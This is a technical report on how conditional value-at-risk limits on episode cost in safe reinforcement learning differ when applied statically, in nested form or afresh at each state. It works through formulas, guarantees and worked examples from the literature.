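# Static, nested and per-state CVaR in deep safe reinforcement learning: which limit on episode cost a trained policy meets

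## What a CVaR limit on episode cost promises

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also assigns a cost to things the agent should not do, such as steering a robot through a hazard zone, and aims for a high reward with the cost under a stated limit. Most methods limit the average cost. Others limit its conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance equal to the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes.

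### The constrained decision process

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the position and speed of a robot and of the obstacles around it. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the step yields a reward and a non-negative cost. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and in deep reinforcement learning a neural network computes these probabilities. One run from start to finish is an episode, the sum of its costs is the episode cost C, and the budget d is the limit. Even under a fixed policy, C is random because starting states, actions and transitions vary between episodes.

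*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses typical values, with simulated robot tasks of up to 1,000 steps and a budget of 25. In the running tasks, each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the episode cost, so the budget allows 25 speeding steps per episode.

The usual problem is to maximise expected reward subject to E[C] ≤ d. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, puts this first among seven formulations and attributes its popularity to the fact that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the same tools handle both. One tool is the cost critic, a network that predicts the cost-to-go, which is the cost still to come from a given state. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of that cost, not only its mean. Another tool is the multiplier λ, an adjustable weight on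 cost. The policy maximises expected reward minus λ(E[C] − d). Training raises λ while the estimated cost is above d and lowers it, but never below zero, while the estimated cost is below d.

Later sections refer to two kinds of policy update. A trust-region update considers only policies whose action probabilities stay within a set distance of the current policy's, and picks the one that scores best on data from the current policy. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) adds a cost limit to this update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman and colleagues, 2017), clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities in its objective, which removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band.

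Critics usually estimate a discounted sum, in which a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a cost 500 steps ahead is reduced to less than 1% of its original value. Many papers also set their limit on the discounted sum, so violations late in a long episode can add almost nothing to the total being limited. "Episode cost" here means the undiscounted sum unless it is labelled "discounted".

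### Why a limit on the mean is not enough

In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget d of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. The multiplier's update depends only on E[C] − d, which is −15 here, so the update is the same as for a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode.

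Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, compare two bell-shaped cost distributions with the same mean but different widths. If the robot fails once its cost passes some level above the mean, the policy with the wider distribution fails more often, but no limit on mean cost can distinguish the two. In practice, Tetteh and Fleming measured worst-decile costs of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget on three navigation tasks, in policies from standard mean-cost methods.

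### VaR, CVaR and the threshold formula

Fix a tail level α, the fraction of worst episodes to consider; α = 0.1 means the worst 10%. The value-at-risk (VaR) is the smallest number that episode cost exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR = min { ν : P(C > ν) ≤ α }

CVaR is the average cost over the worst fraction α. Let q(u) be the u-quantile, the smallest cost that at least a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. Then

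CVaR = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

For equally likely episodes, CVaR is the average cost of the most expensive fraction α. In the 90/10 example with α = 0.1, that fraction is the ten expensive episodes, so CVaR is 100.

The common description of CVaR as the average of the costs beyond VaR is correct for continuous distributions but not in general, as *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) explains. When a single cost value has positive probability, the boundary of the tail can fall within that probability, and CVaR then counts only part of it. With six equally likely losses and a tail of 5/12, the two largest losses count in full and the third largest counts by half, which gives weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. This matters in practice because safety costs are often counts of violations, with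 many episodes tied at zero.

| α | VaR | CVaR | Mean of episodes with C ≥ VaR | Mean of episodes with C > VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 | 100 | undefined |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 100 |

VaR at α = 0.1 is 0, because exactly 10% of episodes cost more than 0. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) defines CVaR as the mean of outcomes at or above VaR. Taken literally, that definition averages all hundred episodes and gives 10, the ordinary mean. Kim and Oh's definition uses a strict inequality and gives wrong values at the other two levels. Neither algorithm computes CVaR from these definitions, so the errors don't affect them, but someone who copies one of the definitions into evaluation code can get a badly wrong number.

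The safer route is a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*:

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[(C − ν)⁺] / α }

Here (x)⁺ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and ν is a threshold. Raising ν by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by P(C > ν)/α times that amount. The two changes cancel when P(C > ν) = α, and that ν is the VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved the formula for the case where no single cost has positive probability, but it also holds when some do.

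For the 90/10 policy with α = 0.1 and any ν between 0 and 100, only the ten expensive episodes exceed ν, each by 100 − ν. So E[(C − ν)⁺] = 0.1 × (100 − ν), and the whole expression equals ν + (100 − ν) = 100. When ν is below 0 the expression equals 100 − 9ν, and when ν is above 100 it equals ν, so it is larger than 100 in both cases. The minimum is therefore 100, every ν from 0 to 100 attains it, and the VaR is the left end of that interval. At α = 0.2 the expression between 0 and 100 becomes 50 + ν/2, and its minimum is 50 at ν = 0.

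The formula is useful for training because, once ν is fixed, it requires only an ordinary expectation over episodes, which an algorithm can estimate from samples. Every ν also gives an upper bound on CVaR, so a policy meets the limit if the expression is at most d for at least one ν. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use the formula to adjust the policy and ν together.

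Some methods estimate or bound CVaR using only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost. Kim and Oh assume a Gaussian cost, for which CVaR at α = 0.1 is about μ + 1.755σ. The 90/10 policy has μ = 10 and σ = 30, so this formula gives about 63, but the true CVaR is 100. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, assume nothing about the distribution's shape and use a worst-case bound that amounts to μ + σ√(1/α − 1). For the 90/10 policy, the bound is 10 + 30 × 3 = 100, which equals the true CVaR because no distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a higher one. For distributions with a lower CVaR, the bound is too strict and rules out policies whose CVaR is within budget.

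### From CVaR to a percentile guarantee

If the CVaR of episode cost at level α is at most d, then C exceeds d with probability at most α. The proof takes two lines:

1. VaR ≤ CVaR ≤ d, since CVaR is an average of quantiles and none of them lies below VaR.
2. P(C > d) ≤ P(C > VaR) ≤ α, since d ≥ VaR and by the definition of VaR.

With d = 25 and α = 0.1, at most one episode in ten has a cost above 25 in the long run. Readers will usually take a CVaR constraint to mean this percentile guarantee, and the rest of this report uses it as the standard for comparison.

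Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, reach the same conclusion with an argument that works for any threshold, not only the best one. Suppose the expression in the formula is at most d for some ν below d. Rearranging gives E[(C − ν)⁺] ≤ α(d − ν). Since (C − ν)⁺ exceeds d − ν in every episode over budget, at most a fraction α of episodes can be over budget. The bound that leads to CVaR is the tightest of the convex bounds of this type that they consider.

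A CVaR limit also restricts how far the bad episodes go over budget. For any x above d, the episodes that cost x or more contribute at least x × P(C ≥ x) to the tail total, α × CVaR. Costs are non-negative, so the other episodes in the tail cannot reduce that total, and the limit keeps it at or below αd. Therefore P(C ≥ x) ≤ αd/x. With the same numbers, at most 2.5% of episodes can cost 100 or more.

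The converse does not hold. The 90/10 policy exceeds 25 in exactly 10% of episodes, so it meets the percentile guarantee at α = 0.1, but its CVaR is four times the budget. It would still meet that guarantee if each of its ten bad episodes cost a million. A CVaR limit, in turn, does not keep every episode within budget. If nine of the worst ten episodes cost 20 and the tenth costs 60, their average is 24, so the policy meets the limit.

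Whether the extra strictness is worth having depends on how much it matters how far an episode goes over budget. If crossing the budget destroys the robot, the size of the overrun hardly matters, and the percentile is the natural target, with CVaR as a conservative stand-in that is easier to optimise. If a cost of 1,000 is much worse than a cost of 30, the percentile doesn't capture the difference. But CVaR is harder to estimate. Sarykalin and colleagues note that CVaR estimates are less stable than VaR estimates because they depend on the extreme tail. Tangri and Calliess found that sample estimates of CVaR are unstable at small α, as are estimates from the direct alternative of counting the episodes that go over budget.

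### Two ways of writing the level

Papers define α differently. Kim and Oh use it for the tail fraction, as this report does, so the worst 10% is α = 0.1. Ying and colleagues use it for the confidence level, so the same tail is α = 0.9. Confusing the two can make a failing policy appear to pass, because the worst 90% of the 90/10 episodes cost 11.1 on average, which is under the limit of 25.

A paper's description of CVaR can contradict its formula. Chow and colleagues divide by 1 − α, which makes α a confidence level, but describe CVaR as the average of the "worst-case α-fraction" of losses. The quickest check is the threshold formula, where the tail fraction is the quantity that divides the expectation.

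### Whole episodes and single states

CVaR as defined above applies to C, which is one number per episode. A policy update works on single states, making some actions more likely in a state and others less likely, based on what a critic predicts from there. When the limit is on the mean, moving from episodes to states causes no problem. Achiam and colleagues start from an exact identity, in which the difference in expected discounted cost between two policies is a weighted average, over the states the new policy visits, of how much its actions add to the old policy's expected cost-to-go.

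CVaR does not add up in this way, because the CVaRs of an episode's parts do not determine the CVaR of the whole. Suppose an episode has two halves, and each half costs 100 in one tenth of episodes and 0 otherwise. Each half then has a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1. The whole episode has a CVaR of 200 if the expensive halves always fall in the same episodes, and 100 if they always fall in different ones. The mean is 20 in both cases.

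When a paper writes CVaR ≤ d and then updates its policy state by state, readers can easily miss that the limit could apply to different quantities. An algorithm might apply CVaR once to the whole episode, separately at every state, or in nested form, with each step's CVaR computed from the next step's. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) moves within one sentence from the cost distribution at a state and action to a limit on the CVaR of the policy's cost return. Tetteh and Fleming separate the quantities and call them "not interchangeable": a distributional critic estimates discounted cost-to-go from one state and action, a multiplier may follow the costs of recent whole episodes, and their evaluation takes the CVaR of undiscounted episode totals.

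## Tell apart the three ways of applying CVaR over an episode

In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) distinguish three ways of applying CVaR to a sequence of decisions: precommitted (called static below), nested, and fixed (called re-applied below). With the same tail level α and the same task, the three can lead an agent to different actions.

### The three definitions

Let c₀, …, c_T be the step costs and s₀, …, s_T the states. The episode cost is C = c₀ + … + c_T. A vertical bar means "given".

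Static CVaR applies CVaR once, from the start, to the whole episode cost:

static CVaR = CVaR_α( c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T | s₀ )

This is the quantity behind the percentile guarantee.

Nested CVaR works back from the end. Let N_t(s) be the nested value of state s at step t, with a value of zero after the last step. Then

N_t(s) = CVaR_α( c_t + N_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) | s_t = s )

and the nested CVaR of the episode is N₀(s₀). Each later state enters this calculation as a single number, its own nested value, and the distribution of costs behind that number plays no further part. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives a small example with no decisions in it. Two fair coin flips lead to four equally likely endings, and the two most expensive cost 4 and 2. At α = 0.5 static CVaR is the average of those two, which is 3. Nested CVaR takes the worse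 side of the coin at both flips and gives 4.

Re-applied CVaR is the CVaR of all the remaining cost, taken afresh in each state with the same α:

R_t(s) = CVaR_α( c_t + c_{t+1} + … + c_T | s_t = s )

There is one such number for every state and step. At the start, R₀(s₀) equals the static CVaR of the same policy, so the two are easy to confuse. They differ when an algorithm uses R_t(s) in later states to choose actions or impose a limit. Gagne and Dayan trace this version to distributional reinforcement learning, where the agent takes the action whose predicted outcomes have the best CVaR.

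### A two-stage example

Gagne and Dayan's main example has two decision points, A and B. They state it in rewards, and subtracting each reward from 2 gives the costs used here. The episode starts at A, where the agent can stop at a cost of 6 or go on. If it goes on, the episode ends at no cost with probability 0.9 and reaches B with probability 0.1. At B, "left" costs 4 with probability 0.1 and 1 with probability 0.9, while "right" costs 2 for sure. The cost of stopping at A is too high for that option to matter yet, so the comparison is between going left and going right at B after going on from A. The tail level is α = 0.1.

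| Choice at B | Episode costs | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR | Re-applied CVaR at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0 (90%), 1 (9%), 4 (1%) | 1.3 | 4 | 4 |
| right | 0 (90%), 2 (10%) | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |

The worst 10% of episodes are the ones that reach B. In those episodes, the average cost is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 for left and 2 for right, which are the values in the static column.

The nested calculation starts at B and works back to A. The worst 10% of outcomes after left all have a cost of 4, so B has a value of 4 under left. Its value under right is 2. At A, the worst 10% of next states are all B, so A has the same value as B. Re-applied CVaR at B equals the nested value at B because only one random step remains.

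With a budget of 1.5, a limit on static CVaR allows left and rules out right. But an agent that recomputes CVaR at B compares 4 for left with 2 for right, and picks right. Its episodes then have a static CVaR of 2.0, which breaks the limit even though right looks like the cautious choice from B. Left also has a lower average cost per episode, 0.13 against 0.20, and exceeds 1.5 in 1% of episodes, against 10% for right. A limit of 1.5 on nested CVaR allows neither.

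This failure comes only from the tail level. Per-state limits have a separate problem, which is that cost-to-go leaves out past costs, but that doesn't matter here because the agent has incurred no cost before it reaches B. Predicting the agent's later choice doesn't prevent the failure. A critic trained on the agent's own behaviour will predict "right at B" from the start and correctly put the CVaR at A at 2.0, but at B the agent still compares 4 with 2. More generally, *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization* (2024) cites counterexamples by Lim and Malik (2022) in which learning with this way of choosing actions converges to neither the static nor the nested optimum.

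### Time consistency

An agent is time-consistent if it later makes the choices it planned. The best plan at A under static CVaR includes choosing left at B, but re-evaluating at B with the same α favors a different choice. Gagne and Dayan compare this with hyperbolic discounting, in which people make resolutions and abandon them when the time comes.

A closely related property concerns evaluations of risk. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) takes its definition from the operations researcher Andrzej Ruszczyński. If two sequences of costs are identical up to some step, and from that step on one is never riskier than the other, then it must not be riskier at the start. CVaR with a fixed α lacks this property in the example, because right is less risky at B and no different anywhere else, yet riskier from A.

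The reversal can happen in every branch at once. *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals* (Pflug and Pichler, 2015) gives an example in which a fair coin leads to one of two branches, each with two equally likely costs. Plan X costs 52 or 28 in the first branch and 60 or 0 in the second. Plan Y costs 59 or 11 in the first and 59 or 7 in the second. At α = 2/3, X has the lower CVaR in both branches (46 against 47 in the first, 45 against 46 in the second) but the higher CVaR from the start (49 against 47). An agent that minimises CVaR would therefore choose Y at the start but prefer X after the coin toss, whichever branch it reached.

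Whether this is a defect of static CVaR depends on what the limit is for. Shapiro (2008), writing about optimisation, asks that the best decision in a state not depend on states that can no longer occur. Static CVaR violates this principle. Left has the lower static CVaR at B only because most episodes never reach B; if the chance of reaching B rose above one third, right would have the lower static CVaR. But a limit on the worst 10% of episodes applies to the whole set of episodes, including those that ended early at no cost, so an agent that ignores those episodes at B is no longer working towards that limit.

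Nested CVaR satisfies Shapiro's principle because the value of a state depends only on what can follow it. It is also time-consistent in the sense of Coache and colleagues, because lowering the value of a later state can never raise the value of an earlier one. They restate Ruszczyński's theorem that a risk measure over time is time-consistent if and only if it has this recursive form. The theorem assumes that a cost already known adds directly to the risk of what follows, and that a sequence of zero costs has zero risk.

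However, *Beyond CVaR* (2025) points out that consistent evaluation implies a time-consistent policy only when the optimal policy is unique. Suppose the zero-cost ending in the example instead offered a choice between a cost of 0 and a cost of 1. If the policy chooses right at B, nested CVaR at A is 2 either way, so a policy that chooses the cost of 1 still counts as optimal from A. Working back from the end and choosing the best action in every state avoids such policies.

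These ideas come from mathematical finance and operations research. In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath set out axioms for "coherent" risk measures, a class that includes CVaR, and in 2007 they and Ku studied such measures over several periods. *Time Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Boda and Filar, 2006) bases a concept of time consistency on the "principle of optimality" of dynamic programming, which solves a decision problem backwards from its end. It shows by example that CVaR over several stages need not be time consistent in this sense. In 2010 Ruszczyński developed dynamic programming with nested risk measures for Markov decision processes.

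### Keeping to the static plan

An agent can follow the static plan if it changes the tail level during the episode. At A, the worst 10% of episodes are all the episodes that reach B. Once the agent is at B, only those episodes are possible, so the matching level is 1.0, where CVaR is the ordinary mean. The mean cost is 1.3 for left and 2 for right, so the agent still chooses left.

Pflug and Pichler proved a general version of this. For costs, and with α as the tail fraction, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, write it in a form equivalent to

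CVaR_α( C | s ) = max over ξ of E[ ξ(s′) × CVaR_{αξ(s′)}( C | s′ ) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and ξ(s′) is a weight that multiplies its probability. The weights lie between 0 and 1/α, and their average under the original probabilities is 1, so the reweighted probabilities still sum to 1. The formula also gives the level the agent should use in state s′, which is αξ(s′) instead of α.

In the two-stage example, the state after A is B with probability 0.1 and the free ending otherwise. At α = 0.1 the largest possible weight is 10. Giving B that weight leaves a weight of 0 for the free ending and sets the level at B to 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, so the value for left is 0.1 × 10 × 1.3 = 1.3. Giving B a weight of 1 would keep the level there at 0.1, where left has a CVaR of 4, but would contribute only 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4. Keeping α fixed at B therefore gives the wrong static value, because it counts only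 a tenth of the episodes that matter.

Applying the same correction to plans X and Y gives the two branches weights of 5/4 and 3/4, which change the original level of 2/3 to 5/6 and 1/2. Plan Y now has the lower CVaR in both branches (39.8 against 42.4, and 59 against 60), which matches the ranking at the start.

The level rises after bad luck, as in the two-stage example, and falls after good luck. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, describe a chain in which the agent fails with probability 0.05 at each step and receives a reward if it survives to the end. If the level starts at 0.3, it falls to 0.26 after one safe step and 0.22 after two. Episodes that fail take up part of the 30% tail, so a smaller fraction of the surviving episodes belongs to it. In one of their navigation tasks, the static agent takes a riskier route past a lava pit at first,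 then stays further from the pit towards the end. They call this an inverted "house money" effect because gamblers tend to do the opposite, taking more risk when they are ahead.

The decomposition is exact for a fixed policy, but it can fail when used to search for the best policy. Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed searching by choosing the best action for each state and level. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which this procedure fails however finely it divides the range of levels. The procedure picks the best actions separately for each possible set of weights, but a real policy has to fix its actions before the worst set of weights applies, so the procedure can report a CVaR that no policy achieves. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*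 (Godbout and Durand, 2025) constructs a problem in which no single policy that depends on state and level is optimal for every starting level. Hau and colleagues' result does not affect methods that track accumulated cost or reward instead of the level.

### How nested risk compounds

The weights also help explain why nested CVaR can be so much higher than static CVaR. Chow, Tamar and colleagues show that static CVaR is the highest expected cost that can result from multiplying the transition probabilities by factors whose product along any episode is at most 1/α. At α = 0.1, that product can be at most 10. Making B certain uses the full factor of 10, so left still costs 4 only one time in ten. Nested CVaR allows a factor of up to 10 at every step, which is enough to make both B and the cost of 4 certain.

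The gap between nested and static CVaR can widen over a longer episode. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* includes a chain of four steps, each with a 10% chance of a loss and a 90% chance of a gain. If each loss has a cost of 1 and each gain a cost of 0, nested CVaR at α = 0.1 is 4, because it counts every step as a loss. Static CVaR is about 1.56, because few episodes contain more than one or two losses. Each further step adds 1 to nested CVaR.

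Gagne and Dayan's variant of the two-stage example shows how this affects decisions. Whichever action the agent takes at B, it now has a 10% chance of moving to a further state, D. From D it has a 10% chance of moving to E, and from E a 10% chance of incurring a cost of 7. All the other new endings cost 2. The cost of 7 therefore has a probability of 0.001 from B and 0.0001 from the start.

At α = 0.1, each of those 10% chances makes up the whole tail at its own step. The nested value is therefore 7 at E, and also at D, B and A. The nested agent stops at A because stopping costs only 6. It incurs that cost in every episode to avoid a cost of 7 in one episode out of 10,000. The extra loss barely affects the static and re-applied agents, and both go on. If the original outcomes at B keep their proportions within the remaining 90%, going on and then left has a static CVaR of about 1.38.

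Nested CVaR can be lower than static CVaR, so it is not simply a stricter version of it. In the chain with a 5% chance of failure per step, if failure costs 1 and α = 0.1, failures make up half of the worst 10% of outcomes at each step. Nested CVaR therefore treats the 5% chance as a 50% chance, and over two steps it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Static CVaR is 0.975, because 9.75% of episodes fail and they make up nearly all of the worst 10%.

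Nested CVaR also depends on when the uncertainty resolves during the episode. Left's episode costs are 0, 1 and 4 with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. If a single random draw at the start decided among them, nested CVaR would equal static CVaR, 1.3. The draw happens in two stages, so nested CVaR is 4. A list of episode costs, however long, is therefore not enough to compute nested CVaR. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, criticise nested measures for this and for being hard to interpret. They note that static measures are easy to interpret, but that the best policy may depend on the history of the episode as well as on the current state.

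### Three agents in a gridworld

Gagne and Dayan also compared the three versions in a task with more states. An agent starts in the top left corner of a grid. It reaches the goal by leaving on the right, quits by leaving on the left, and lands in lava if it falls off the bottom. Subtracting each outcome's reward from 3 gives costs of 0 for the goal, 5 for quitting and 18 for the lava. Each move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often as moves to the left. Gagne and Dayan computed a policy for each version at α = 0.18.

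- The static agent heads for the goal from every state, even in the bottom row, next to the lava.
- The re-applied agent sets out for the goal but turns back to quit if it slips into the second or third row.
- The nested agent quits from the start.

In the bottom row, the static agent presses on, although an agent that began an episode there with α = 0.18 would head left. The static agent has slipped down from the top, so it is already in one of the bad episodes that make up the starting state's tail. Its level has risen, and pressing on gives a better CVaR for the whole episode than quitting. The re-applied agent treats the bottom rows as if the episode had just begun, so it abandons a plan that was good when judged from the starting state. The nested agent never sets out, because the risk of later slips compounds as its CVaR is calculated back to the first state.

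Gagne and Dayan computed the static policy with the method of Chow, Tamar and colleagues, using 21 levels, so it may not be optimal, given Hau and colleagues' later finding. The two-stage example shows the same conflict between static and re-applied CVaR with arithmetic that readers can check, so the contrast does not depend on the gridworld alone.

### Where the three versions agree

At α = 1 all three versions reduce to the expected cost, and as α approaches 0 all three approach the worst possible cost. Both extremes are time-consistent. Pflug and Pichler identify these as the two cases in which a decision-maker can re-apply an ordinary coherent risk measure at the same level and stay consistent. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2012) shows that, among nested combinations of coherent measures that each depend only on the distribution of outcomes, only the same two cases, the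 expectation and the worst case, yield an overall measure that also depends only on that distribution.

Between the extremes, whether the agents act differently depends on the task. In the original two-stage example, right has the better CVaR at B at any level below 0.3, and left does at any level above it. The nested and re-applied agents both use α at B, so they switch at α = 0.3. For small α, the static agent's level at B is ten times α, because only one episode in ten gets there, so this agent switches at α = 0.03. The agents choose differently only for α between 0.03 and 0.3, a range that includes the common choice of 0.1. In the gridworld, Gagne and Dayan also found that the three policies became more alike at lower and higher levels, with every agent either quitting at once or heading for the goal from every state.

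Agents can choose the same action even when their versions of CVaR give it different values. At α = 0.5 all three agents choose left at B, but left has a static CVaR of 0.26 and a nested CVaR of 0.32, so it would meet a budget of 0.3 under static CVaR and exceed it under nested CVaR. In simple tasks, the three versions can be indistinguishable. Gagne and Dayan fitted models of risk-averse choice to 792 people's decisions in a two-step psychological task with yes-or-no rewards, and the three versions gave equivalent results. An algorithm's success in such a simple environment would be little evidence of which CVaR it controls.

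## Work out what each version guarantees about episode costs

If the static CVaR of episode cost is at most d, at most a fraction α of episodes have a cost above d. The same limit on another version of CVaR implies something different about whole episodes, which can depend on episode length or on how start states vary. Below, costs are non-negative and undiscounted, and α is 0.1, unless stated otherwise.

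### A separate limit for each start state

Many environments draw a new start state for each episode, for example a new arrangement of hazards. Static CVaR pools the episodes from all start states and takes the worst fraction α of the pool. A limit on re-applied CVaR at every state includes a separate limit for each start state s₀:

CVaR_α( C | s₀ ) ≤ d

With only one start state, this is the static limit and the full static guarantee follows. With several, only part of it does.

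The percentile guarantee still holds for the whole pool of episodes. From each start state, at most a fraction α of episodes cost more than d, and the fraction in the whole pool is an average of these fractions, so it is also at most α. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) proves more generally that if the chance of a total loss beyond some level is at most α in every state that could arise later, it is at most α now. The proof averages conditional probabilities.

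A CVaR limit that holds for each start state can fail when episodes from all start states are pooled. Suppose α = 0.2 and there are two equally common start states. Episodes from the first always cost 50. Episodes from the second cost 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Both states have a CVaR of 50, because episodes that cost 100 make up half of the second state's worst 20%. In the pool, 5% of episodes cost 100 and 50% cost 50, so the worst 20% consists of the 5% that cost 100 and another 15% that cost 50, which average 62.5. The pooled CVaR is higher because episodes that cost 50 replace the zero-cost episodes in the second state's tail.

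*Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control* (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2017) gives an example from car insurance with α = 2/3, so CVaR is the average of the worst two-thirds of outcomes. A driver passes or fails a safety exam with equal probability. After a pass, the three equally likely costs are −5, −5 and 20, where a negative cost is a refund. After a fail, they are 5, 5 and 10. The CVaR is 7.5 after either result, but before the exam it is 10, the average of the worst four of the six outcomes. A CVaR limit of 9 is therefore met after either exam result but exceeded before the exam.

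According to the survey, Artzner and colleagues (2007) proved that CVaR lacks this property. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures and dynamic performance measures* (2023) constructs counterexamples for many other distortion risk measures, which, like CVaR, reweight the quantiles of a distribution.

With non-negative costs, though, there is a ceiling on how far the pooled CVaR can rise. Suppose that a fraction z of the episodes from one start state belong to the pooled tail, and spread their total cost over all the episodes from that start state. If z is at most α, the result is at most αd, which is what the start state's own worst fraction α could contribute. If z is larger than α, these episodes cost at most d on average, because adding cheaper episodes to the worst fraction α cannot raise its average. The result is then at most zd. Both αd and zd are at most (α + (1 − α)z)d. Over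 all start states z averages α, so the pooled tail contributes at most α(2 − α)d. Dividing by α gives

static CVaR ≤ (2 − α)d

In the first example this ceiling is 90, and the pooled CVaR can come very close to it. If a fifth of the start states always cost 50, and the rest cost 10,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise cost nothing, each start state has a CVaR of 50 and the pooled CVaR is 89.8.

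At α = 0.1 and d = 25, the ceiling is 47.5. By the same inequality, a limit of 13.1 from every start state guarantees a static CVaR below 25, however much the start states differ.

### Averages of per-state CVaRs

A limit on the average CVaR over start states is much weaker than a limit on the CVaR of each start state. Suppose half the start states always lead to an episode cost of 1.9d and the other half always lead to no cost. The average of their CVaRs is 0.95d, which meets the limit of d, but half of all episodes cost more than d and the static CVaR is 1.9d.

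The average of the start states' CVaRs never exceeds the static CVaR. By the threshold formula, the CVaR from start state s₀ is the minimum over ν of ν + E[(C − ν)⁺ | s₀]/α, and each start state can have its own best ν. Static CVaR has to use a single ν for the whole pool, and the average of separate minimums cannot exceed the minimum of the average. In other words, CVaR is concave in the cost distribution. The average equals the static CVaR if one ν is optimal for every start state, for example when all start states have the same cost distribution.

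*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) proves the same inequality for every distortion risk measure. The survey's proof for CVaR uses weights that move probability towards bad outcomes. In an average of per-state CVaRs, the weights must average 1 within each state, so each state keeps its original probability. Static CVaR can move probability between states and put all of it on the worst ones.

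Limiting the average CVaR over start states to d still limits the mean cost. The mean cost from each start state is at most its CVaR, so E[C] ≤ d. The worst fraction α of episodes cannot contribute more to the mean than all episodes together, so static CVaR is at most d/α. At α = 0.1 that is ten times the budget, and a policy can reach it. If one start state in ten leads to a cost of 250 and the others to no cost, the average CVaR is 25 and the static CVaR is 250. The limit also gives no useful percentile guarantee. If 99% of start states lead to a cost of 1.01d and the rest to no cost, the average CVaR is just under d, but 99% of episodes are over budget.

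Limiting the average of re-applied CVaR over all the states an episode visits does not limit even the mean episode cost. Cost-to-go shrinks as the episode proceeds, so later states lower the average. If a policy incurs a cost of 0.048 at each of 1,000 steps, every episode costs 48, but the cost-to-go averages about 24 over the visited states, which is under a budget of 25. The gap is larger when the costs come early. A 1,000-step episode with a cost of 20,000 at the first step and nothing afterwards has an average cost-to-go of 20.

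### Nested CVaR can be above or below static CVaR

Under the tower rule, the mean of the conditional mean costs is the overall mean cost. Samuelson and Yang (2018), in *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, point out that CVaR has no such rule. The CVaR of conditional CVaRs therefore generally differs from the CVaR of the total cost, and it can be larger or smaller.

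Nested CVaR is much higher than static CVaR over long episodes with many small, independent risks. Suppose each of 1,000 steps has a 2% chance of a cost of 1. That 2% makes up a fifth of the worst 10% of outcomes at each step, so each step's CVaR is 0.2. Because the steps are independent, these values add up to a nested CVaR of 200. The episode cost has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.4, so its static CVaR is only about 28. To reduce nested CVaR to 25, the policy would have to cut the chance of a cost to 0.25% per step. The mean episode cost would then be 2.5 and the static CVaR about 5.6.

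In the earlier two-step chain, where each step has a 5% chance of failure, nested CVaR is 75 and static CVaR is 97.5 if a failure costs 100. After a safe first step, some episodes cost 0 and others cost 100, but the nested calculation gives that state a single value of 50. Static CVaR is calculated over whole episodes, so it can include the ones that cost 100 and leave out the ones that cost 0.

Iancu and colleagues describe a common belief among practitioners that applying a risk measure repeatedly compounds the risk and so gives a higher value. They also find the argument, made informally, in work by Roorda and Schumacher (2007, 2008), and they refute it with an example at α = 0.75. The example has two steps, with four equally likely branches at each, and so 16 equally likely endings. Converted so that every ending costs 0 or 1, it contains two policies:

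- Under the first, all endings in two of the branches cost 1, and so do half of the endings in the other two. The worst 12 endings all cost 1, so static CVaR is 1, but nested CVaR is 8/9.
- Under the second, three of the four endings in each of three branches cost 1, and the fourth branch costs nothing. Nested CVaR is 1, but static CVaR is 3/4.

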